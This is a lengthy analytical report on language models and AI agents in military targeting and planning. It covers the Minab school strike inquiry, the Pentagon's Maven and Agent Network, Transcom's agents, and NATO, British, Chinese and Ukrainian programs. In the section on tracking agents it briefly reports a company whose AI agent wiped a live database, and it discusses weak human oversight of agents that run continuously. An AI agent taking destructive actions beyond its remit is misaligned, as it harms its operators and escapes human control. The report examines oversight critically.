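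There is strong evidence that the target data was old. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst noticed changes and recorded a remark in 2019, but in an intelligence tool not linked to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In March, a source had already told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the targets appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

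There were also warnings that the information was old. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed another check, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of the CNN report, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few of the posts.

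All these details come from anonymous officials, and several outlets may have spoken to the same people. Still, the accounts are consistent, and the satellite images are independent evidence that the site had changed.

Later evidence about AI concerns how people used it. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found heavy reliance on AI among the causes of the strike. Some Centcom staff expected MSS to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target.

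This is compatible with Albergotti's conclusion in March that humans were to blame. People left the wrong label in the database, and other people apparently assumed the software would catch it. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is right that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. There is also no public evidence that Claude or any other language model handled the school's record.

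Software may have contributed less directly, by making it practical to attack so many places at once. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalize the targets. People made that decision, but they might not have ordered an assault on this scale if preparing it had required thousands more staff.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have found the school by looking more closely at the images or searching the internet. This is plausible for an agent with access to both. An agent that could read only the official database would have found a Revolutionary Guard naval facility and could have written a confident summary of it. Even a correct warning might not have helped if commanders were already overriding the warnings they had. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon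 adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchecked assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what militaries already do.

The Pentagon had not released its official findings by November 26, O'Connor reports. Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to investigate, and the investigation went to Centcom for review in April. Trump said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault and that he didn't think the US was to blame. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council publicly concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war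 crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd.

### Agents at Transportation Command

Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops, cargo and fuel for the rest of the US military. When the war began, it put data scientists and engineers in its operations center, next to the officers running the movements. Officers brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first working version of a tool in MSS. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they made about 33 applications in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

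One tool read State Department cables and summarized those that might affect Transcom's work, such as new limits on overflights or the use of bases. Another summarized the last 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements, including how many were late. The commander could ask for this summary each morning and get it in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said this used to take a team of four or five people hours.

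The team used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product inside MSS that coordinates and retrains AI agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. Other tools predicted demand for munitions from how quickly forces were using them, or filled gaps in data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and boats. If an airfield hasn't reported its fuel for two days, an estimate of 200,000 liters may be better than a blank field, but planners need to see that it is an estimate. Otherwise, they could send tankers to a base with no fuel left.

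Transcom first used agents operationally after Spain decided on March 2 to block access for the campaign. More than a dozen KC-135 tanker aircraft left the bases at Rota and Morón. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that staff asked their AI tools how much capacity they would have if they moved the tankers to various other places. This task suits an agent well because it requires looking up and comparing many facts about many airfields, and planners can check a proposed airfield by calling it. A mistake can still affect the fighting, since a strike aircraft that needs fuel on the way can't attack if its tanker is in the wrong country.

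Nearly all of this comes from Samuelson, who was describing his own command's success. The Vanguard USA found no independent confirmation of the 33 applications or the time savings. The total also includes dashboards and other tools, not just agents. Samuelson reported that about half of the tools were still in use by the autumn. This may be his most useful figure, because staff presumably drop tools that don't help them, although they can also keep a tool that is fast but slightly inaccurate.

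### Budget and spread

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo also put the CDAO in charge of the whole system. Manson expected MSS to become a program of record by the end of September, according to an interview that TechYes reposted. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. CSIS doesn't give a separate figure for MSS.

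The number of MSS users is uncertain. There were more than 20,000 in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months. CSIS estimates 80,000 by assuming that the number doubled twice after May 2025. A firmer figure is that about 5,500 Marines used the system in one month in the summer of 2026. Since October 1, a new license has let every Marine command, including the reserves, use MSS. The previous license covered only certain units, and only on the secret network.

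Many of the new users won't work on targets. The Marines already file their routine situation reports through a Maven application. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was extending MSS to supply, readiness and budget data, and that the war had shown it needed a better view of its munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov. Growth in the number of accounts is therefore weak evidence that language models are doing more of the targeting.

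The models in MSS are also likely to change, since the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude when CSIS published its explainer. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply models for classified networks, but it was unclear whose models MSS would use. If Claude is replaced, the assistants that staff have built in Agent Studio would run on a different model, which may summarize the same file differently, so each unit would have to test its assistants again.

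## What is the Pentagon's Agent Network meant to do?

Agent Network is a Pentagon project for agents that continuously monitor intelligence and bring options to commanders without being asked. With Maven's assistants, staff usually start by asking a question or uploading a file. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the project in an AI strategy sent to senior Pentagon leaders on January 9 (Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, 2026).

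### The January strategy

The strategy was one of three memos that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The strategy lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Agent Network is the second, and Hegseth wanted it to develop agents for "AI-enabled battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This ranges from the theater plans that Thunderforge works on to the last steps of a single strike. It could include all eleven handoffs, but Hegseth didn't specify what agents would do in any of them.

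Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want it to do. An agent is poorly aligned if it has learned that finding launchers earns approval and starts calling every long truck a launcher. Hegseth didn't define the word, which can also mean agreement between offices. He may have meant that, since the passage concerns adoption rates and the length of work cycles, but the AI research meaning is the more natural reading in a memo about AI.

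On that reading, the sentence is too general for targeting. Delaying a tool that summarizes cables wastes some hours of work, but delaying one that finds launchers could lead to deaths if a launcher fires first. A tool that reports launchers that don't exist could also lead to deaths. Which risk is greater depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well people catch its mistakes, and the memo has no estimate of either.

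Hegseth's passage on "blockers" is also ambiguous. He wanted to eliminate "blockers to data sharing", and his list continues with security approvals, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. He may have wanted faster tests or fewer of them. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not imposed by law. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses the memo's demand for speed alongside binding provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which the board can't waive.

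The CDAO had to measure how quickly each project deploys its software, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and effect. Accuracy could count as part of the effect, but an agent that sends more alerts might score well simply because more people open it.

### The launch in June

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on June 25, 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline for a first demonstration. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options within seconds. The CDAO leads the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The release names two companies, Palantir and a start-up called Lumbra. It also mentions "frontier AI companies"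 but doesn't specify whose language models the agents will use.

"Within seconds" probably refers to the time between a finding and a set of options on a screen. People would still need time to estimate civilian harm and review a strike's legality, and the release doesn't mention either step. The strike as a whole may therefore speed up much less than the drafting of options.

Officials said the first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. "Predictive targeting" doesn't appear in the release and seems to have no public definition. It could mean predicting where a known target will be. For example, if a launcher has visited the same farm on three nights, an agent could suggest watching the farm on the fourth. It could also mean predicting what will become a target, such as a warehouse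 that will probably hold rockets next week.

These two uses need different evidence. If the launcher doesn't come, acting on the first prediction wastes a few hours of drone time. A strike on the warehouse would rest on a guess about its future contents, and US doctrine requires staffs to positively identify a target before they attack it. Staffs can reasonably use a prediction to decide where to look, but not as a substitute for that identification.

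### When agents watch without being asked

According to CSIS, a Maven user selects a detected target and then compares ways to strike it. An officer who asks an assistant about vehicles near a bridge knows what the question did not cover, such as the other side of the river. With continuous scanning, the software selects what to bring to an officer's attention before the officer has asked anything.

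Suppose agents check 4,000 vehicles in a region each day, and 10 of them are rocket launchers. The agents give each vehicle a score and alert the commander's staff when the score passes a threshold. These invented results show two possible settings:

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Total alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 80 of 3,990 | 89 | 10% |
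| High | 6 of 10 | 8 of 3,990 | 14 | 43% |

With the low threshold, nine alerts in ten are false, and the staff may soon stop reading them carefully. The high threshold produces a much better list but misses four launchers. The commander sees 14 alerts with options attached and has no reason to ask about the other 3,986 vehicles. Nobody rejected the four launchers, and any later approval covers only vehicles on the list. The person who set the threshold, perhaps an engineer months earlier, had more influence over those four than the commander did.

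Commanders have always depended on filters. An intelligence officer who picks ten reports for the morning briefing leaves out hundreds, and may choose badly when tired. Agents can at least read every report. But a commander can ask the officer what nearly made the list, and officers at three commands will probably overlook different things. If three commands use the same agent with the same threshold, they may all miss the same kind of launcher. Showing the staff a random sample of rejected vehicles each day would help them notice such misses.

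The problem gets worse if alerts also control the sensors, as in the alerting design that Tadross and Jonker propose for Scale AI. The sensors then take new images of a truck that the agents flag, which may raise its score further, but take none of a truck below the threshold. The Pentagon hasn't announced that Agent Network will move sensors, so this may not apply to it.

The agents' reach also depends on whether they can connect to old databases. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that much of the Pentagon's data sits in aging systems that other programs can't query directly, according to MeriTalk's *DOD's AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*. He didn't mention Agent Network, but agents can't scan a system they can't reach, so the absence of an alert could mean either that nothing happened or that the relevant system wasn't connected. The analyst's remark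 about the school in Minab was in an unconnected tool of this kind.

### Is the release consistent with the strategy?

According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The January strategy also covers "kill chain execution". The two statements are consistent if "execution" means helping people carry out a strike. For example, an agent could track a truck, prepare the order and pass it to the crew once a commander has approved it, without choosing the target or firing the weapon.

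However, the promise in the release would still allow an agent to confirm a detection, nominate the truck and recommend one weapon over another, as long as a person makes the final choice. How much it rules out also depends on what "select" means. With the high threshold above, the software picked 14 vehicles out of 4,000 and the commander chose from those. The Pentagon would presumably count only the commander's choice as selection.

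Officials have described the human role in different ways. Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". MeriTalk refers to humans in "supervisory roles", which is closer to a human on the loop. The release describes what the system does now and sets no limit on later versions. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's website still uses the January wording about kill chain execution.

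Army Cyber Command, which has no announced part in Agent Network, shows how such a limit can change. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that people were checking all of its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also said the command reviews daily and weekly which tasks agents may do alone, and gives them more as they improve. This is a sensible way to introduce agents on a computer network, where staff can often see and undo a mistake, but it would be harder to copy in targeting, where a strike can't be undone and a missed target may never be noticed.

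### Lumbra's software

Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, and Michael Hiebert, a former special forces infantry officer, founded Lumbra in 2025. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the three parts of Lumbra's platform, LumbraOS, based largely on the company's account. Nebula coordinates the agents and traces each claim they make to its original source. StarChart links facts from different datasets and tags them by sensitivity. Astrolabe enforces the customer's rules, tests each agent before use and monitors its behavior afterward.

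Customers can combine models from different suppliers. In a hypothetical case, one agent might use one company's model to read intercepted radio messages while a second uses another company's model to search image labels. StarChart could link a call sign from the messages to a truck in the images. If Nebula then reported that the truck belonged to a rocket unit, an officer could open both sources and judge whether the link was justified. This would help because a wrong link between two accurate reports is hard to notice in a summary. Nebula can't trace a claim that no agent made, though, so tracing would help with false alerts but not with the four missing launchers.

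According to Lumbra's job advertisement *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform*, Nebula's agents also have memory, stored as text, files and other formats. An agent that watches a valley for weeks needs a record of what it saw on earlier days, but that record can also preserve a labeling error for weeks.

On Amazon's software marketplace, Lumbra advertises *Nebula* as having "human oversight on every agent action". It would be hard for a person to review every action by agents that scan all day. If the agents made 1,000 tool calls an hour, a supervisor would have to review one every 3.6 seconds. Lumbra may mean that people can inspect any action in a log afterward, which is much easier to provide.

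It is also unclear how Lumbra and Palantir divide the work. According to the release, Palantir provides the command software behind Maven, and Lumbra provides orchestration, so Lumbra's agents may run on top of Palantir's data and screens. But Palantir has its own product for coordinating agents, AI Hivemind, which Transportation Command used during the Iran war.

### Money, tests and progress

No contract value for Agent Network seems to be public. Wheatley mentions a multimillion-dollar contract for Lumbra, but the customer is an unnamed intelligence agency. The $25 million that Lumbra raised in November came from investors. For another CDAO agent project, the contractor Agile Defense (2026) announced in May an initial $2 million for a year's work on agents for office tasks. That project uses an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many normal contracting rules. The Pentagon increasingly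 prefers such agreements, and an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they make sweetheart deals easy. It is unknown whether Agent Network uses one.

The June release promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but does not specify a schedule, a standard or who will do the testing. Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy for intelligence, said in April that a team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). This suggests the methods were still in development two months before the launch. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends that the CDAO fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, where they would work alongside the people who use the agents.

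A useful test would have to count the launchers the agents missed. Testers could run the agents on records from past days for which investigators later established where every launcher was. If testers checked only the alerts, the high threshold in the example would look four times as good as the low one, even though it missed four launchers and the low one missed only one.

Frequent model changes will make testing harder. Hegseth wants new models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and each may score the same truck differently. The Pentagon could avoid a new security approval each time by approving the surrounding system once and swapping models inside it, but somebody would then have to repeat the accuracy tests after every swap or accept not knowing whether the old results still hold.

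Little is public about the network's progress since June. Hegseth's memo requires monthly reports to the deputy secretary, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any results from them. It also doesn't seem to have announced which of the three commands has working agents, or whether anyone has used the agents outside a demonstration.

### Can anyone keep track of the agents?

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Pentagon intelligence security official, who doesn't work on Agent Network, as saying that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge. The article paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them will be "nearly impossible". The official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, which makes the warning more credible. But the warning was about agents across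 the whole department, so it isn't evidence of a fault specific to Agent Network.

Personnel built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks with a Google tool on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI site, according to an unnamed Pentagon source cited by Potomac Officers Club. Many of these agents probably do trivial jobs or haven't been opened since the first day. But reviewing each one for an hour would take 50 people about a year.

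Defense One also cites a mathematical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the Indian software company Infosys. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. If a task needs more computation than that, the model can't work out the answer and may make one up. For example, twenty drones can be matched to twenty suspected launchers in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and a model that replies in one line can't have compared them all. But ordinary optimization software finds the best match quickly without trying every combination, and an agent can call that software as a tool. Sikka's objection is therefore strongest when an agent does the calculation itself, and it doesn't cover simpler mistakes, such as an inaccurate summary.

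Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call", citing a company whose agent wiped a live database. That company presumably noticed quickly, but a military staff might not learn that its agent had failed to flag a launcher until the launcher fired. The log would contain the launcher's low score but no decision by an officer to ignore it.

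MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants to use Agent Network to offer agents through one common network, so that units don't have to build their own. This might make the agents easier to govern, because one tested agent with one log is easier to check than many built separately. But somebody would need the authority to switch the agent off at all three commands when it fails.

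## What are other countries building?

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, with language models that help staff read intelligence reports and write exercises. The British Army's Asgard program covers many of the same steps as Maven, from detection to strike, but no public account seems to mention a language model in it. In China, patents, papers and tenders propose many military uses for DeepSeek and similar models, but there is little evidence of working systems. Ukraine has given every user of its battlefield software an AI assistant, but the assistant is meant to explain the software.

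### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of an AI-enabled warfighting system from Palantir on March 25, 2025, only six months after NATO had outlined what it needed. The agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), names the user as Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The announcement lists large language models among the system's AI applications, and targeting and planning among its purposes, but doesn't specify which models are used for which tasks.

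Lt. Col. Amanda Gustave is chief data officer at SHAPE, that command's headquarters in Belgium. Her conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (2026), list two deployed models, Mistral Small from the French company Mistral and Meta's Llama. Both companies release models that customers can download and run on their own servers, so NATO could keep using the two models even if it fell out with the developers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

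The slides describe two jobs. The first is to build an order of battle, which is a list of the enemy's units and equipment, for use in wargames and simulations. Software identifies people, places and things in raw intelligence reports, suggests how they are related, and links them in a network of records. Prompts guide the suggestions, so a language model probably makes them. If one report mentions six howitzers at a quarry, and another describes the same guns as an artillery battery near a limestone pit, the model could record two batteries and give the simulated enemy twice as many guns as the real one. Gustave calls the relationships "suggested", which implies that an analyst can reject them, but the slides don't describe that check.

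The second job is handling data on the readiness of NATO's own forces. The 32 member countries report this data in different formats, and AI tools clean it up. Staff can then question a language model about it when they decide which forces to request for a plan. Both jobs come early in the chain, in reading intelligence and preparing courses of action.

NATO has published more about Maven's use in exercises. Exercise staff need to invent many events, such as a cyberattack on a port, for the headquarters in training to respond to. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes a tool in Maven that drafts a storyline and events for planners to edit. During the exercise, a second tool proposes what the enemy might do after each allied move. In a small trial at the exercise Loyal Leda 2026, staff also gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents and had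 it help write events for the unscripted phase.

Exercise planning is a sensible place to start using language models, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of a planner's time. However, the practice could do harm over time if staffs train for years against an enemy that behaves as a language model predicts. NATO's training centers plan to compare the new method with the old one, including how long events take to write and how credible the enemy's actions are. They don't seem to have published any results yet.

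### Who uses it, and for targeting?

NATO first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. A larger exercise, Steadfast Duel, followed that October and involved more than 7,000 people. Kucukaksoy and Lester (2025), in *STEADFAST DUEL 2025*, report an experiment there with a command system that used LLMs. They don't name the system, but it was probably Maven, since *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) announced in August that NATO would use Maven in the exercise.

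By March 2026, SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the Maven Smart System, and the command at Norfolk in Virginia was due to get it that spring. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." On June 22, the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. It also received approval to run on NATO's classified network, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). The communications agency had confirmed that the software met the command's requirements, but this did not show whether staffs had learned to use it well. Some subordinate headquarters were still waiting for it.

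The system has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an interview with the two American officers who lead the work. An example from one of them, Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, shows that the system supports targeting. If a country shares a satellite image on the condition that NATO doesn't use it for targeting, a tag on the image keeps it out of the targeting screens. Language models make such a rule harder to enforce. If a model summarizes the image's description for an analyst, the summary needs the tag too, or the restricted information will reach the targeting staff as ordinary text.

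The program's leaders want to go much further. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) quotes the director, Col. Arnel David, on connecting "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, he imagines a "Digital Staff Officer" that offers a tank commander several courses of action and predicts their consequences, with a human in the loop for any lethal attack. No public account seems to describe a language model in NATO's Maven proposing a strike. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, told The Times that NATO would choose targets with this system in a war with Russia. Mosley was talking about the whole platform, which his company sells.

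Several allies remain wary. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that Germany and France haven't adopted Maven for their own forces, and that the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it in April. He objected to a private company's staff having access to a national military database. In response to the wider worry about American suppliers, Mosley said that neither Palantir nor the US government can switch the system off remotely. France was testing a rival, Arcadia, in June 2026. The Dutch government chose Palantir's software, but the lower house of parliament wants an alternative within two years. If more countries build their own systems, the language models NATO uses may receive only the data those systems pass on.

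### Britain's Asgard

The British Army started Asgard in October 2024 to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. It awarded contracts in January 2025 and tried the result that May with its 4th Light Brigade in Estonia. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* (2025) traces the software involved, step by step:

1. A small drone films a vehicle, and Altra, software from the German company Helsing, identifies it in the video.
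2. Altra writes a message in a standard format that gives the type of target and its position.
3. Anduril's Lattice passes the message on to Sitaware, the Danish-made command software in which the commander decides what to attack.
4. A program called PRIISM supports the legal review, the estimate of civilian harm and the choice of weapon.
5. The request goes to the artillery's fire-control software or to an HX-2 attack drone.

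None of these steps requires a language model, mainly because the programs all use a message format with set fields for the position and the type of target. A language model would be more useful where information arrives as free text, such as a patrol's written report.

Some of Asgard's newer software does work that a language model could do. In an exercise in 2026, a NATO corps headquarters under British command worked from an unused platform below Charing Cross station in London with a tool called Asgard Decide. Soldier (2026), the Army's magazine, describes an analyst using it to cut 1,000 images of targets down to the 20 that matter, and claims that it can turn days of staff work into hours. It also says the system can bring in information in other languages. Sorting images is normally a task for computer vision and ranking software, while translation suggests a language model, but the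 article doesn't identify one. (It mentions ChatGPT only as something the reporter might have used on a laptop.)

The British Army's contractors could well add language models. In January 2026, the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that would develop decision-support tools for Asgard over four years, according to the campaign group Drone Wars in *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*. Defense sources told Breaking Defense that the long-term plan is for Asgard to find targets, choose weapons and alert the aircraft or missiles by itself, with commanders "on-the-loop" giving final confirmation (*UK's Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia*, 2025). If an attack can't proceed without that confirmation, the commander is in the loop, so either the label or the description of the plan is imprecise.

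Palantir's role in this is unclear. Breaking Defense doesn't list it among the companies for the 2025 trial. However, Britain has a separate partnership with Palantir, and Forsal.pl counts Britain among the countries that chose the company's software. There doesn't seem to be any public information on which of the software's language-model functions, if any, British forces use.

### China's patents, tenders and the 48-second claim

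Most of the evidence on China comes from patent filings, tenders and contracts. A patent filing describes an invention that may never get past a prototype. A tender shows that a military office wants to buy something, and a contract shows that a company has agreed to build it. The software would be comparable to NATO's Maven only if there were evidence that a military unit uses it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months that requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny fraction of the notices on the army's procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. They still show a clear preference for DeepSeek over other AI models, as The Decoder's summary of a Reuters investigation mentions only one procurement document that named Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown also reports that some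 pilots are under way, the strongest sign that parts of the Chinese military have gone beyond planning.

In a 2025 patent filing, Beihang University in Beijing proposed using DeepSeek to improve how a drone swarm decides what to do about small, slow, low-flying targets, according to DroneXL (2025). This is close to the targeting decisions that Asgard handles. A language model might set priorities for the swarm, though it would be an odd choice for steering the drones from second to second. Asia Times reports that a company called Landship, in a paper promoting its own services, also claims that DeepSeek can pick out military targets in satellite images and support commanders' planning.

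*Artificial Eyes*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future, judges it very likely that China's military and defense industry have built intelligence tools on a mix of Chinese and foreign models. The foreign models probably include some from Meta and OpenAI. Analysts in NATO and in China may therefore be using models from the same American company to read reports about each other. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, published in the newsletter China: Technosphere, claims that China launched a military language model as early as 2023 for planning, allocating forces and analyzing intelligence. That claim still needs confirmation from a second source.

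The most quoted Chinese result comes from Xi'an Technological University, where a team under Professor Fu Yanfang reported in May 2025 that its DeepSeek-based system could process 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters, in a report carried by CTech, wrote that the system "was able to assess" these scenarios, but could not verify the claim. However, *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (GMT8 Press, 2025), which relays the university's own notice, describes a system that automatically generates scenarios for simulations. Generating a scenario is much easier than assessing one, because it means setting out the terrain, the forces and their starting positions rather than working out who would win and what a commander should do.

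The comparison with humans is also implausible if taken literally. Planners who completed 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would spend about 17 seconds on each. Even a hundred planners working separately, without sleep, would have less than half an hour per scenario. More likely, planners need 48 hours to prepare one scenario by hand, which is consistent with the wording in GMT8 Press.

The reported 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds works out to about 208 a second. A language model would need a great deal of computing power to write that many full descriptions, but it could much more easily write one template and let ordinary software fill in the variations. Ten kinds of terrain, ten weather conditions, ten enemy forces and ten friendly ones already make 10,000 combinations, many of them nearly identical. This is a guess, because the press reports don't explain the method, but if it is right, the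 result is both true and unremarkable. It is a university's research claim, and nothing in these reports shows a military headquarters using the system.

### Ukraine's DELTA

Ukraine has more combat experience with battlefield software than the other countries in this section. Volunteers began DELTA, its main command system, in 2016, and the Defense Ministry took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. More than 200,000 members of the armed forces now use it.

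*AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) describes an assistant that answers questions about how to use DELTA. A soldier can ask how to build a route and get instructions with pictures. The assistant doesn't plan the route, and it draws only on approved information about the system. It handles about a quarter of the questions that users submit through the web page, and requests to the support team through that channel have fallen by about 27 percent. The ministry doesn't name the model or give a launch date. The assistant is probably a language model, but it works as a help desk and has no part in any of the eleven handoffs.

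The AI that Ukraine uses to find targets is mostly computer vision. The ministry says it cuts the time analysts spend searching images and video for enemy equipment by up to 90 percent. NATO Allied Command Transformation is also adding its own AI model to DELTA for eventual use at the front, but doesn't specify the type of model in its description. Ukrainian units may well use language models on intercepted messages or captured documents, and an army at war has good reasons not to disclose this.

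### How far has each one gone?

The table gives the furthest stage for which there is public evidence, so the real position could be further along.

| Program | What a language model does | Date | Furthest stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven | Helps list enemy units, answers questions on readiness, drafts exercise events | 2025–2026 | In service and tested in exercises | Official releases; slides by Gustave |
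| Britain's Asgard | Nothing identified | 2025–2026 | Exercises, for the system as a whole | Soldier; Calibre Defence |
| Chinese projects | Generates scenarios, supports intelligence work, may guide drone swarms | Mostly 2025 | Research, patents and tenders, with some pilots | Jamestown Foundation; Recorded Future; Reuters |
| Ukraine's DELTA | Probably answers questions about the software | Launch undated | In service during the war, outside targeting | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |

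On this evidence, NATO is ahead of the other three in connecting language models to intelligence and planning, but behind the United States, which has used Maven's language models in a war. Part of NATO's lead comes from the United States, since NATO bought the software from an American company and American officers run the program.

The ranking of NATO above China is the least certain part. NATO has to win over 32 governments and several skeptical parliaments, so it announces each milestone and lets its officers give interviews. China's military publishes some of what it wants to buy and little about what it receives. The public record on China consists of a few dozen tenders and some hints of pilot projects. It might look much the same if a Chinese headquarters had a system as capable as NATO's, and it would also look like this if most of the tenders had produced chatbots that nobody uses.

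Even NATO, which has been relatively open, has disclosed little about how well its models work. Its releases give the number of users and the date of each approval, but not how often the models assign a gun to the wrong battery. Britain has shown reporters its headquarters and its phones, but hasn't disclosed what kind of AI is sorting the targets.

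## How good are courses of action written by language models?

In published tests, language models write plausible military plans within seconds. With some human help, the best of these plans scored close to a human expert in a simple computer game. The plans are worse for fighting in cities and for lopsided fights. Most of the evidence comes from games and written scenarios, and very little comes from working military staffs.

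### What makes a plan good

US Army staffs usually check a course of action against five criteria. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes four of them in its instructions to a language model. The table paraphrases the paper's definitions, except that it gives the ordinary meaning of "complete", because the paper's version only makes sense in a computer game. The last column uses the earlier example of the suspected launcher at the farm, which may leave within half an hour.

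| Criterion | Question | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Would it accomplish the mission? | Jam the crew's radios, which leaves the launcher able to fire |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | Send a jet that is 40 minutes away |
| Acceptable | Is the advantage worth the cost and risk? | Drop a bomb large enough to hit the school 300 meters away |
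| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Repeat the drone strike from option 1, two minutes later |
| Complete | Does it cover who does what, when, where and how? | Strike after the truck leaves the village, with nobody assigned to follow it |

The criteria exclude drafting speed and the number of options. A model can write twenty options in a few seconds, but they may all be essentially the same. Somebody also has to check them. At three minutes each, that takes an hour, and the truck will have left by then. Fast drafting is still valuable if the staff use the time they save for checking, or if the situation changes and they need a new plan quickly.

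### COA-GPT and its computer game

Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army's research laboratory, tested their system on a modified map of the strategy game StarCraft II. In the scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Game units represented real equipment. For example, siege tanks represented Abrams tanks.

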